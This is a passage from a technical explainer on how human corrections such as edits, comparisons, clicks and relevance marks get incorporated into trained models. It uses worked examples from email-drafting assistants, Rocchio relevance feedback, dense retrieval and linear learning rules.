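# Methods for incorporating human corrections into trained model behaviour

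## What a correction is and where it can change a trained model

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that an automatic procedure has adjusted using examples. Search engines, robot controllers and chatbots can all be trained models. A correction is any signal from a person that one of the model's outputs was wrong or could be better, such as a click on a thumbs-down button, a choice between two answers, a rewritten paragraph or a turn of the steering wheel. Researchers began feeding such signals back into search systems in the 1960s. By 2026 they were training language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) on the edits users make to drafts. The technical problem has stayed much the same. The designer has to turn a person's correction of one output into a change that shows up in outputs nobody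 has corrected yet.

Most of what follows uses the example of an assistant that drafts email replies, which its user keeps shortening before sending. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study writing assistants of this sort and explain why such edits are worth collecting. Users make them for their own purposes, without pay, and the edits can reveal a preference for short replies that users may never have told the assistant about and may not be fully aware of.

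### Weights, activations and one gradient step

The model is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input (the incoming email) and $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers $h$, computes $Wh+b$ from its own weights (a matrix $W$ and a bias vector $b$), applies a fixed non-linear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The vectors computed along the way are called activations. The model computes new activations for each email using the same weights.

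Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the wanted one. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted text. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight against its slope,

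$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning means taking more of these steps on a model that has already been through training, usually with a smaller and more specific set of examples.

Suppose the email assistant only had to decide how long a reply should be, and allowed $w$ words for each question in the incoming message. With $w=50$, it drafts 100 words in reply to an email with two questions. The user cuts the draft to 60. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals $\tfrac12(2w-60)^2=800$, and its slope is $2(2w-60)=80$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight $w$ falls by 8, to 42, and the next draft for a two-question email is 84 words long. The slope is now 48, so a second step lowers $w$ by 4.8, to 37.2, and the draft to about 74 words. Further steps bring $w$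 closer to 30.

The second step was smaller than the first because the slope had changed by then. Since the same $w$ applies to every email, a message with five questions now gets 186 words instead of 250, even though the user has never corrected one.

### What each form of correction carries

| Form | In the email case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | A thumbs-down on a draft | What was wrong with it |
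| Comparison | Picking the shorter of two drafts | How much better it is, and whether either is good |
| Rewritten output | Cutting 100 words to 60 | Which of the changes mattered, and why |
| Remark | "Too long, just confirm the time" | How far the advice reaches |
| Intervention | Stopping a reply before it goes out | What the assistant should have done instead |
| Replacement fact | "The office is in York now" | What else follows from the fact |

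Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put nearly all of these on a common footing. They treat a correction as a choice from a set of options $C$, which the person may see laid out or may only have had in principle. Let $r$ be the reward function, the unknown rule that scores behaviour by how much the person wants it. The chance of choosing option $c$ is then

$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

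Here $\psi$ maps each option to a behaviour, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. The learner uses the formula to infer the reward function from the person's choice, giving less probability to reward functions under which that choice was unlikely.

On this account, a correction is informative to the extent that the person rejected alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a grid with a rug in it. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal rules out a preference for walking on the rug, but leaves open whether reaching the goal matters. A full demonstration settles that too, because the person could have shown a path that stopped short. The learner can infer from a press of the off switch only that standing still from that moment on is better than carrying on.

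The weakness is that the learner often has to guess the set of options. An email user who leaves a draft alone may have been content with it or in a hurry. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) raises the same difficulty for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People press an optional button mainly when they feel strongly, so a click should not count the same as an answer to a direct question.

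Comparisons are the most common form of human feedback in language-model training. Each one contains at most one bit of information, as *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) notes, and doesn't record how strongly the evaluator prefers one option. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example of the problem this causes. An evaluator always values behaviour A at 1, but values behaviour B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, having overlooked its merit. A wins most of the comparisons, even though B's average value is 4. Numerical ratings would record the difference, but people calibrate them badly and disagree more about them than about comparisons.

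Remarks can convey information that marks and rankings cannot. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback for text generation, gives the example of a reader's complaint that an output "Misses the ethical concerns". In the experiments of *LILO* (2025), which used a person's comments to guide an optimisation procedure, a single statement could outperform as many as 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons. This result counts messages rather than effort, and the paper concedes that the effort of writing a sentence is hard to compare with the effort of clicking. Some remarks take no extra effort because people make them unasked in ordinary conversation with a model, and *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) proposes collecting those. Remarks are difficult to use because a comment such as "too long" has to be interpreted and turned into a change in the text.

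A rewritten output is the most versatile form of correction. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises it as the original behaviour plus a difference. Misra and colleagues show that one edit can be used in three ways. The 60-word reply can be an example to imitate, the winner of a comparison with the 100-word draft, or the source of a penalty that grows with the amount of text the user changed. Imitation works well if the edited reply is close to ideal, but a busy user may cut the worst paragraph and send the rest. The comparison needs only the weaker assumption that the edit was an improvement.

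Replacement facts are the narrowest corrections. Researchers who edit facts in models write them as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (office, located in, York). *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses this format. The content is exact, but the triple doesn't include the new postcode or the fact that the old parking instructions are now useless.

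### Four places where a correction can enter

The user's preference for short replies could enter the assistant in several places. The simplest is the context, the text that the model receives along with the email. Someone can add "keep replies under 60 words" or paste in three earlier edits, and delete them later. The second is the activations. A designer might compute a steering vector from the contrast between short and long replies and add it to one layer's activations while the model runs. The third is the weights, which can be changed by fine-tuning on the edited drafts or by editing the weights more directly.

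*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three mechanisms and counts training on human preferences as a kind of fine-tuning. Such training does change the weights, but the correction enters earlier, through the training objective, so it helps to treat the objective as a fourth place where a correction can act. Here the designer trains a second model to predict how much the user would cut from any given draft, then trains the assistant to keep that prediction low. This lets the assistant learn from drafts the user never saw, but it can also learn the wrong behaviour from the second model's mistakes.

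How separate are these places? Less than they look. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, analysed the transformer block, the unit from which most language models are built up. They show that running the block with some context gives the same result as running it without that context after a small change to the weights of one of its layers. *Why Steering Works* (2026) brings steering and fine-tuning under one expression for a layer,

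$$(W+\Delta W)\,h+(b+\Delta b).$$

Local fine-tuning changes both the weight matrix $W$ and the bias $b$. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) changes only $W$, by adding a small trainable matrix product to the frozen weights. A steering vector changes only $b$.

Where a correction is applied affects what it can do. The term $\Delta W h$ depends on the activations and so on the email, while $\Delta b$ is the same for every email. A fixed vector for brevity therefore shifts the activations at that layer by the same amount for a meeting confirmation and a letter of condolence, though later layers may respond to the shift differently. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes another difference, which comes from the network's structure. Many networks compute some function $F(x)$ and then add the input back, giving $x+F(x)$. Fine-tuning changes $F$ and leaves the $x$ term fixed, whereas steering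 after the sum acts on both terms together. Each method can therefore express functions that the other can't, and in the paper's experiments, training both jointly beat the best result of either alone.

### Four demands on any method

A correction should fix the case at hand, carry over to similar cases, leave other behaviour unchanged, and persist after later corrections. The first three criteria are standard in work on editing facts, where they are called reliability, generality and locality. (Ostermann and colleagues instead use "reliability" to mean stable behaviour under repeated trials and varied inputs.) The fourth matters when edits arrive one after another, as users' corrections do.

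The second and third demands are in tension, as the one-weight assistant shows. Once $w$ has gone from 50 to 30, the reply to a five-question email is 150 words long instead of 250. The correction has carried over well if the email is from a colleague asking about lunch, but if a client is asking about five clauses of a contract, the shorter reply is a side effect that the user did not ask for and may not notice until the client complains. A richer model could treat contracts separately, but the user only shortened a reply about a meeting, and no method can work out from that single edit what they want done with contracts. The boundary between the two kinds of email has to come from more corrections, from what the model already contains, or from a guess by the designer.

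Measurements show the same tension. *KLOD* (2026) made 3,000 sequential edits to an eight-billion-parameter language model. In one comparison, its method scored 44.75 on locality, while two rival methods scored 1.87 and 1.83. Its method also scored 99.70 on the edited facts. The paper still describes the result as a trade-off between generalization and locality, and does not claim to improve on every measure.

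The fourth demand is hard to meet, even for methods designed to meet it. In *EtCon* (2025), reliability fell from 73.5% to 58.2% as the number of sequential edits grew to 3,000, and success on paraphrased questions fell from 63.1% to 48.7%. A fine-tuning baseline in the same test started at 16.6% reliability and fell to nearly zero.

### When one addition equals many steps

Gradient training is slow, and several correction methods avoid it by computing a vector once from examples and adding it. Rocchio's formula for search engines adds an average of relevant documents to the query. A steering vector shifts a model's activations, and a task vector (the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before) shifts its weights. When does adding a vector give the same result as repeated gradient steps?

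Start from weights $\theta_0$. After $k$ steps the total movement is

$$\theta_k-\theta_0=-\eta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\nabla L(\theta_j).$$

Every term uses a gradient measured at a new point, whereas a vector computed once at the start contains only $\nabla L(\theta_0)$. This makes no difference for $k=1$. For larger $k$, $k$ copies of the first step give the same answer if the gradient stays constant, and generally a different one if it doesn't. In the email example, five copies of the first step lower $w$ by 40, to 10, and the two-question reply shrinks to 20 words. Five steps that each recompute the gradient give 63 words. Subtracting 20 from $w$ would give exactly the 60 words the user wanted, and with one weight and a squared error, some multiple of the first step always works. With many weights, the gradient usually changes direction as well as length, and then no multiple of the first gradient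 reaches the same point as the $k$ steps.

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove the matching result for task vectors. If fine-tuning is a single step computed on all the data, the task vector is exactly $-\eta\nabla L(\theta_0)$, and adding the vectors from several tasks equals one step of joint training with a suitable step size. After more passes through the data, the summed vectors differ from joint training by a term of order $\eta^2$, which depends on the curvature of the loss (how fast its gradient changes). *Model Merging* (2026) restates the theorem. The proof covers plain gradient descent, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly hold for other common optimisers such as Adam.

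Halving a finished update gives a different result from training with half the learning rate. Two steps at a learning rate of 0.1 took $w$ from 50 to 37.2, and half of that movement leaves $w$ at 43.6. Two steps at a learning rate of 0.05 leave it at 42.8. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) derives the general form of this gap. Both procedures halve the sum of the gradients measured at the start, but halving the update also halves the effect of the first step on the second, while halving the learning rate reduces that effect to a quarter.

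All this assumes that the added vector is a gradient, but an average of examples need not be the gradient of any loss the designer cares about. Anyone proposing an additive method therefore has to show that its vector points in the same direction as a gradient step, and that the gradient changes little over the distance moved.

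## Relevance feedback in search engines, from 1965

In the search systems of the 1960s, users corrected a search by marking some of the first few results as relevant or not relevant. The program then changed the query to suit the marks and searched again. Joseph Rocchio developed this procedure, called relevance feedback, in the mid-1960s while working on SMART, an experimental search system that Gerard Salton led at Harvard and later at Cornell. Rocchio and Salton (1965) argued in *Information search optimization and interactive retrieval techniques* that one-shot keyword searches normally gave poor results, and that users should therefore help steer the search.

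Harman, in *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques*, explains why users have trouble improving their own queries. They often search with words that most of the documents they want do not contain. They have already made their best attempt at describing what they need, so further changes tend to be random, but they can still recognise a useful document when they see one.

### Moving the query

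SMART represents every document as a vector, with one number for each term in the vocabulary. This number, the term's weight, is high if the term is frequent in that document and rare in the rest of the collection. SMART represents a query the same way. It scores a document by the inner product of the two vectors, multiplying the query's weight by the document's weight for each term and adding up the results. It then lists the documents from highest score to lowest.

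Take a vocabulary of three terms, (jaguar, car, cat), and a user who wants to read about the animal but types only "jaguar". The query is $(1,0,0)$. A document about cars, $(0.8,0.6,0)$, scores 0.8, and a document about cats, $(0.6,0,0.8)$, scores 0.6, so the wrong one comes first. The user has seen neither of them yet, but has marked two other results. One, $(0.8,0,0.6)$, was relevant and the other, $(0.6,0.8,0)$, was not. Rocchio's formula for the new query is

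$$q_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,q+\beta\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{d\in R}d-\gamma\,\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{d\in N}d,$$

where $R$ is the set of documents marked relevant and $N$ the set marked non-relevant. Each of the two averages is a centroid. If any term ends up with a negative weight, the program sets that weight to zero. Cummins (2017), in *Relevance Feedback and Query Expansion*, gives $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.75$ and $\gamma=0.15$ as reasonable values. With these,

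$$(1,0,0)+0.75\,(0.8,0,0.6)-0.15\,(0.6,0.8,0)=(1.51,-0.12,0.45),$$

which becomes $(1.51,0,0.45)$. The unseen cat document now scores 1.266 and the car document 1.208. The order has changed, even though the user never typed "cat".

The centroids come from working out which query would best separate the relevant documents from the rest if someone already knew which were relevant. The average score of the relevant documents minus the average score of the others equals $q\cdot(c_R-c_N)$, where $c_R$ and $c_N$ are the two centroids. For a query of fixed length, this difference is largest when the query points along $c_R-c_N$, which is also the gradient of this difference with respect to the query. In practice the user marks only a handful of results, so the centroids are rough estimates, and the working formula includes the original query to keep the new one close to it.

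The formula uses fixed values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and does not account for how wrong the first ranking was. Marking the same documents therefore moves the query equally far whether the cat page ranked just below the car page or far below it.

### Why negative marks get less weight

In the jaguar example, the change in ranking came almost entirely from the relevant document. Using it alone would still have put the cat document first, by 1.32 to 1.28, while using only the non-relevant one would have left the car document ahead, by 0.728 to 0.546.

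This is fairly typical. Relevant documents tend to resemble one another, so moving the query towards their centroid brings it closer to other relevant documents. Non-relevant documents can be about anything, and moving away from a page about cars doesn't favour pages about the animal over pages about the football team. Non-relevant results also tend to contain the user's search terms, because the engine matches on those terms, so subtracting the results lowers the terms' weights. Subtracting the car page reduced the weight of "jaguar", the user's only search term, by 0.09.

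Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, got better results by weighting relevant documents at $\beta=0.75$ and non-relevant ones at $\gamma=0.25$ than by weighting both equally or ignoring the non-relevant ones.

The choice of non-relevant documents to average also affects the new query. *Learning Routing Queries in a Query Zone* (Singhal, Mitra and Buckley, 1997) showed this for standing queries, which filter a stream of incoming articles. One query concerned "Star Wars", the American missile-defence programme. When the researchers counted all the other articles in the collection as non-relevant, "soviet" got a weight of 2.81 in the new query. When they used only non-relevant articles on similar subjects, the weight fell to 0.467. The word separates articles on missile defence from articles on everything else well, but it hardly separates articles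 about this programme from other articles about missiles. Using only the non-relevant articles on similar subjects made the standing queries 8 to 12% more effective.

### When one centroid is not enough

Cummins lists similarity among the relevant documents as a condition for relevance feedback to work. Suppose a trademark lawyer wants pages about both the animal and the car maker, and marks $(0.6,0.8,0)$ and $(0.6,0,0.8)$ as relevant. Their centroid is $(0.6,0.4,0.4)$, and each marked page scores 0.68 against it. A news item about a cat found asleep in a Jaguar, roughly $(0.6,0.57,0.57)$, scores about 0.82, so the averaged query ranks a different kind of page above both of the pages the lawyer marked.

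Changing $\beta$ doesn't solve this, because it only changes how far the query moves towards the same in-between point. The engine could run a separate query for each group of relevant documents, but it would have to work out the groups from the few documents the user has marked.

### A test on six collections

Relevance feedback is easy to overrate because the new query resembles the documents the user marked as relevant, which moves those documents to the top of the second list. In Harman's example, relevant documents at ranks 1, 4 and 8 move to ranks 1, 2 and 4. The score improves a great deal, but the user has already read all three. Researchers usually correct for this by removing every document the user has seen and comparing the old and new queries on the remaining documents, called the residual collection.

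Salton and Buckley used this remedy when they compared twelve feedback methods on six collections. They assumed that a user had judged the top 15 results of each search. For each method, they averaged the precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) at the points where the search had found 25%, 50% and 75% of the relevant documents. The table gives their results for five of the collections, with $\beta=0.75$ and $\gamma=0.25$ for Rocchio's formula.

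| Collection | Documents | Terms per query | Precision before | Rocchio | Ide dec-hi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACM | 3,204 | 10.8 | 0.146 | 0.255 | 0.270 |
| CISI | 1,460 | 28.3 | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.174 |
| CRAN | 1,398 | 9.2 | 0.116 | 0.296 | 0.301 |
| INSPEC | 12,684 | 15.6 | 0.137 | 0.182 | 0.214 |
| MED | 1,033 | 10.1 | 0.335 | 0.563 | 0.631 |

Rocchio's formula improved precision by an average of 70% across the five collections. The best method, with 87%, was "Dec-hi", a variant by E. R. Ide, another member of the SMART project. It adds the relevant documents without dividing by their number and subtracts only the highest-ranked non-relevant one, so its steps are larger and grow with every relevant document the user finds. In the jaguar example it gives $(1.2,0,0.6)$, and the cat document leads by 0.24 instead of 0.058.

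Dec-hi's gain ranged from 47% on CISI to 160% on CRAN. Salton and Buckley attribute much of the difference to query length. Feedback can supply many useful terms that a nine-word query leaves out, but a 28-word query already contains more of them. Collections with poor first results also had more room to improve. Results partly differed on the sixth collection, NPL, which had very short documents. Recording only whether a term was present worked better there than weighting it.

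The gains are large, but they come from tests on small collections with simulated users who judged 15 results per search. Salton and Buckley note that nobody had yet used relevance feedback on a large scale in a working search service, except in special-purpose applications.

### Feedback without a user

Few users have the patience to mark results, and pseudo-relevance feedback is one way to do without their marks. The program treats the top few results as relevant, applies the same formula to them and searches again. The user sees only the second list. No person has corrected anything, but the update is the same as if the user had marked those results as relevant.

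Treating the top results as relevant works when they are mostly good, because they contain related words that the user didn't think of. When they are bad, it reinforces the mistake. Suppose a user searches for "jaguar" wanting the cat, but the top result is the car document $(0.8,0.6,0)$. The program treats it as relevant, and the new query is $(1.6,0.45,0)$. Two other documents, $(0.6,0.8,0)$ about cars and $(0.6,0,0.8)$ about cats, both scored 0.6 under the original query. They now score 1.32 and 0.96. Researchers call this query drift. Another round can make it worse, since the next list will contain more car pages.

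### Changing the documents instead

Rocchio's update lasts for one search. When the next person types "jaguar", the engine starts again from $(1,0,0)$. This is useful when a user has an unusual interest, because the correction doesn't affect anyone else's results. But it also means that a thousand people may each have to make the same correction.

Another member of Salton's group, T. L. Brauen, changed the stored document vectors instead of the query. According to Belew (2000), in *Learning which documents to route*, when a user marks a document as relevant, the program raises the weights of terms that the document shares with the query, lowers the weights of terms that occur only in the document, and gives the document small weights for terms that occur only in the query. Belew calls the method a type of gradient descent, because the mismatch between document and query determines the direction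 of each small change.

In a simple version, each mark moves the document's vector a tenth of the way towards the query. If someone searches for "jaguar" and marks the cat page $(0.6,0,0.8)$ as relevant, its stored vector becomes $(0.64,0,0.72)$. For everyone who searches later, the page's score for "jaguar" rises from 0.6 to 0.64, but its score for "cat" falls from 0.8 to 0.72, although nobody complained about that search. After ten such marks, its "cat" score is down to 0.28, and people looking for cats may no longer find the page.

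### Clicks in place of marks

Neither method has any effect without marks, and most users never gave any. Cummins lists users' reluctance among the main problems of relevance feedback, along with the computation needed to process the long queries it creates and the difficulty of seeing why the new query retrieved a particular document. Harman adds that many people only want one answer or one good reference, so a second, more thorough search does not help them.

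Other users would benefit from relevance feedback but don't realise it. Harman cites a test of a large full-text system in which users believed they had found most of the relevant documents when they had found about 20%.

Clicks require no extra work from users, who have to click to read a result anyway. A search engine can collect clicks in huge numbers and treat each one as a weak sign of relevance. But people mostly see the top of the list, so they click more on the results there, a tendency researchers call position bias. If an engine doesn't correct for this bias, the documents it already ranks highly collect the most clicks and rise further, whether or not they are more relevant.

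Amendola, Mallia and Perego (2026), in *Embedding Surgery*, model the chance that a user examines the result at rank $k$ as $(1/k)^\eta$, so attention falls off faster when $\eta$ is larger. With $\eta=1$, everyone looks at the first result and one person in five looks at the fifth. Suppose that out of 100 users, 30 click the first result and 10 click the fifth. About 20 people looked at the fifth result, so half of those who saw it clicked on it, compared with 30% for the first. Dividing clicks by the chance of examination therefore ranks the fifth result above the first, even though it received fewer clicks.

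CoRocchio, a recent version of Rocchio's method, adds clicked documents to the query, giving more weight to those with more clicks after correcting for their position in the results. The correction depends on a good estimate of how users' attention falls off down the list, and it can't remove clicks that people make by accident or out of curiosity. The "noisy" users that Amendola and colleagues simulated clicked on 20% of the non-relevant documents they examined and on only 80% of the highly relevant ones.

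A missing click is harder still to interpret. The user may have rejected the document, or may never have scrolled down to it.

### The same sum on learned embeddings

SMART's vectors treat "car" and "automobile" as different terms, so "car" in a query does not match "automobile" in a document. Many current search engines use dense retrieval instead. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers or more. The network is trained on pairs of queries and relevant passages so that texts with related meanings get similar embeddings. The engine embeds all documents in advance. When a query arrives, the engine embeds it and looks for the documents whose embeddings have the highest inner product with the query's embedding.

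The final step is the same as in SMART, so Rocchio's sum still applies. Li, Mourad and colleagues (2021), in *Pseudo Relevance Feedback with Deep Language Models and Dense Retrievers*, took the top-ranked passages as relevant, left out the negative part and added the average of the passages' embeddings to the query's:

$$q_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,q+\beta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i.$$

They compared this with a plain average of the query and the $k$ passages, which gives the query a quarter of the total weight when there are three passages and an eleventh when there are ten. Results were better when the query kept at least half the weight and when there were few passages, which is consistent with the risk of drift.

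The update improved all seven dense retrievers in the study on every dataset. It also took little computation, because the engine already had the passages' embeddings. A search took about twice as long as with BM25, a standard word-matching formula, and about a twentieth as long as with BM25 followed by reranking with the neural language model BERT. Li, Mourad and colleagues also tried adding the passages' text to the query and running BERT again. This at least doubled the reranker's running time and helped on one dataset, but had mixed or no effects on the others.

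The retrievers of 2021 used small language models. In *LLM-VPRF*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with three retrievers based on models of seven or eight billion parameters. They tested the retrievers on 13 tasks from BEIR, a benchmark that covers many subjects, and on two years of web-search questions from TREC, an evaluation programme for search. The table shows the change in nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

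| Retriever | BEIR, 13 tasks | TREC web search |
|---|---|---|
| RepLLaMa, fine-tuned for retrieval | +1.0% | +2.1% |
| LLM2Vec, trained to produce text embeddings | +0.2% | +13.4% |
| PromptReps, prompted without further training | −0.4% | +6.3% |

Most of these gains are small, and they are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $k$ after seeing the test results. The retriever with the lowest initial score on the TREC questions gained the most, much as in Salton and Buckley's collections.

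On the BEIR task HotpotQA, all three retrievers got slightly worse even with the best settings for that task. Its questions need facts from two different pages, which resembles the trademark lawyer's problem with a single centroid, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The second search took about 0.005 seconds per query on high-end graphics processors, roughly as long as the first.

Feedback helped a lot in the 1990 tests but little on BEIR. One obvious difference is that the 1990 tests used a person's judgements, but the type of retriever matters too. In *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs*, Jedidi and Lin (2026) gave exactly the same feedback texts to BM25 and to a dense retriever on 13 BEIR tasks they chose. BM25 was 10% less effective than the dense retriever without feedback, but up to 8.5% more effective with it. A plausible explanation is that the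 added texts mainly supply related words, which BM25 lacks and which a dense retriever's embeddings already take into account.

Some of the feedback in that study came from a language model, which wrote eight passages answering the query. The engine treated these as the relevant documents. They were the most cost-effective source of feedback overall. Passages from the collection were most useful when a strong retriever had found them. For BM25, Jedidi and Lin used Rocchio's formula to combine the query and feedback, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.75$.

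Averaging remains the weak point, and *Directional Posterior Feedback Fusion for Query Reformulation in Dense Retrieval* (2026) replaces it with a method that treats each feedback passage as evidence about one direction in which the query should move, rather than as a point to move towards. Different passages can then move the query in different directions, and the query stays near its starting point when the evidence is weak. The paper reports the best overall results among the methods it compared, across several benchmarks and retrievers.

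Amendola and colleagues instead returned to changing the documents. Their method, embedding surgery, takes pairs in which document $d_r$ should rank above document $d_n$ for a query $q$. It then finds the smallest changes to the stored embeddings that put each pair in the right order by a margin $\epsilon$. For a single pair, let $g=q\cdot d_n-q\cdot d_r+\epsilon$ be the amount by which the scores fall short. If $g$ is positive, the smallest change is

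$$d_r\leftarrow d_r+\frac{g}{2\lVert q\rVert^2}\,q,\qquad d_n\leftarrow d_n-\frac{g}{2\lVert q\rVert^2}\,q.$$

This update also adds a vector, but the vector's length depends on the size of the error, and a pair already in the right order doesn't move. In the jaguar example with $\epsilon=0.02$, the shortfall is 0.22. The cat document's weight for "jaguar" rises from 0.6 to 0.71, the car document's falls from 0.8 to 0.69, and the other weights don't change.

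The largest improvement in nDCG@10 was 60.64%, on a set of difficult queries. This test used expert judgements as the target ranking, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to what clicks would achieve. Combining embedding surgery with CoRocchio worked better than either alone. The engine can overwrite the stored embeddings without rebuilding its index, and the corrections carry over to related queries. They also apply to everyone who types the same query, so if a correction ranks the page about the animal first for "jaguar", a person who wants to buy the car will see that ranking too.

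## Relevance feedback tested against gradient descent, from 1996

SMART scores a document by its inner product with the query, so the query is a linear model and its term weights are the model's weights. A program could therefore use a user's marks to train the weights by gradient descent instead of using Rocchio's formula. In 1996, researchers at AT&T and the University of Massachusetts tried both methods on the same documents. A short calculation also shows exactly when the two methods agree for linear models.

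### Rocchio's formula as a gradient step

Let $w$ be the weights and $x$ a document, so that the score is $w\cdot x$. The quantity behind Rocchio's centroids, the average score of the relevant documents minus that of the non-relevant ones, is then

$$J(w)=w\cdot c_R-w\cdot c_N.$$

Its gradient is $c_R-c_N$, so one step uphill gives

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\eta\,(c_R-c_N).$$

This is Rocchio's formula with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=\gamma=\eta$. Multiplying the two averages in $J$ by different constants gives unequal $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and a penalty on long weight vectors gives an $\alpha$ below 1. The usual practice of setting negative weights to zero is the only part that does not follow from the gradient step.

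The gradient doesn't contain $w$, so ten steps at a rate of 0.1 end exactly where one step at a rate of 1 does. For this objective, a single addition can therefore replace any number of gradient steps. The drawback is that $J$ has no maximum. It keeps rising as the weights grow, so the designer has to decide how far to go by choosing $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

Rocchio called a query optimal if it maximises this difference among queries of the same length. But as Lewis, Schapire and colleagues point out in *Training Algorithms for Linear Text Classifiers*, he did not connect the difference to the usual measures of search quality or examine how well such a query would work on new documents.

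### Steps that depend on the error

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published a different rule in 1960. It gives each training document a target $y$, such as $+1$ for relevant and $-1$ for non-relevant, and uses the squared error $(w\cdot x-y)^2$ as the loss. The gradient of this loss is $2(w\cdot x-y)\,x$, so the update for one document is

$$w\leftarrow w-2\eta\,(w\cdot x-y)\,x.$$

The rule still adds a multiple of the document to the weights, but the multiple is proportional to the error, so a document that already has the right score leaves the weights unchanged.

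The link with Rocchio appears when the program averages the gradient over all $n$ marked documents and starts from $w=0$. Every score is then zero, so every relevant document is 1 too low and every non-relevant one is 1 too high. The first step gives

$$w_1=2\eta\left(\frac{|R|}{n}\,c_R-\frac{|N|}{n}\,c_N\right),$$

which is again a weighted difference of centroids. If non-relevant documents outnumber relevant ones, this step gives the negative centroid more weight, the opposite of what Salton and Buckley recommended. The choice of targets matters too. With 1 and 0 instead of $+1$ and $-1$, the non-relevant documents start with no error, and the first step adds only the relevant centroid.

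The two methods differ from the second step on. Suppose a newspaper editor wants a filter for stories about industrial action and has marked five stories. Three relevant ones contain the word "strike", a fourth relevant one contains "walkout", and a non-relevant one contains "football". To keep the arithmetic simple, each story contains only one of the three terms, with a weight of 1. At $\eta=0.5$, the weights change as follows.

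| | strike | walkout | football |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| After 2 steps | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| After 10 steps | 1.00 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| First step added 10 times | 6.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

The first step gives "strike" three times the weight of "walkout" because three times as many stories contain it. Repeating that step never changes the ratio. Under the Widrow-Hoff rule, the error on the strike stories soon falls to almost zero, so later steps mainly change the other two weights, and the three weights approach $(1,1,-1)$.

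Those final weights are still a sum of the editor's examples: a third of each strike story, plus the walkout story, minus the football story. Gradient descent on a linear model that starts from zero always ends with weights that an additive update could have produced, because each step adds multiples of documents. It needs the steps to find how much each example should count, whereas Rocchio's formula fixes those amounts in advance and makes them equal within each group.

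The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s, uses a cruder version of the error. If a document's score has the wrong sign or is zero, the program adds the document to the weights when it is relevant and subtracts it when it isn't. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged. In the editor's case, the program adds the first strike story, skips the other two, adds the walkout story and subtracts the football story. The weights reach $(1,1,-1)$ in one pass and then stop changing. But a relevant document that scores only 0.01 counts as correct, and if no set of weights gets every example right, the weights never stop changing.

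### A rule that multiplies

Jyrki Kivinen and Manfred Warmuth introduced the exponentiated-gradient rule, or EG, in 1994. Its weights can't be negative and always sum to 1. They normally start out equal. For each document, the program multiplies the weight of term $j$ by

$$\exp\big(-2\eta\,(w\cdot x-y)\,x_j\big)$$

and then divides all the weights by their new sum. In the editor's filter, each weight starts at 0.33. With a target of 1 and $\eta=2/3$, the first strike story multiplies the weight of "strike" by 2.43. After the division the weights are 0.55, 0.23 and 0.23, so "walkout" has lost weight because of a story that didn't contain it.

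The rule is additive only on a logarithmic scale, so the same example changes a large weight by more than it changes a small one. Adding a vector of documents to the weights therefore cannot reproduce it.

In *Text-Based Information Retrieval Using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, Papka, Callan and Barto explain that both rules update the weights to reduce the error on the current example while keeping them close to their old values. Widrow-Hoff measures closeness by squared straight-line distance, which leads to an additive step, while EG uses relative entropy, which compares weights by their ratios and leads to a multiplicative step.

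The difference matters when there are many useless terms. Kivinen and Warmuth proved limits on how much worse Widrow-Hoff and EG can do than the best possible weights, a guarantee that Rocchio's formula lacked. Part of the limit for Widrow-Hoff grows with the squared lengths of the best weight vector and the longest document. For EG, that part grows with the logarithm of the number of terms, so going from a thousand terms to a million only doubles it. Both shrink towards zero as examples accumulate.

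### The same marks, three methods

Lewis and colleagues compared the three methods on two kinds of task. In categorization, the program had to decide which stories or abstracts belonged to a category, using examples that human indexers or editors had sorted. In routing, it had to pick relevant documents for a standing query, using documents that assessors had judged.

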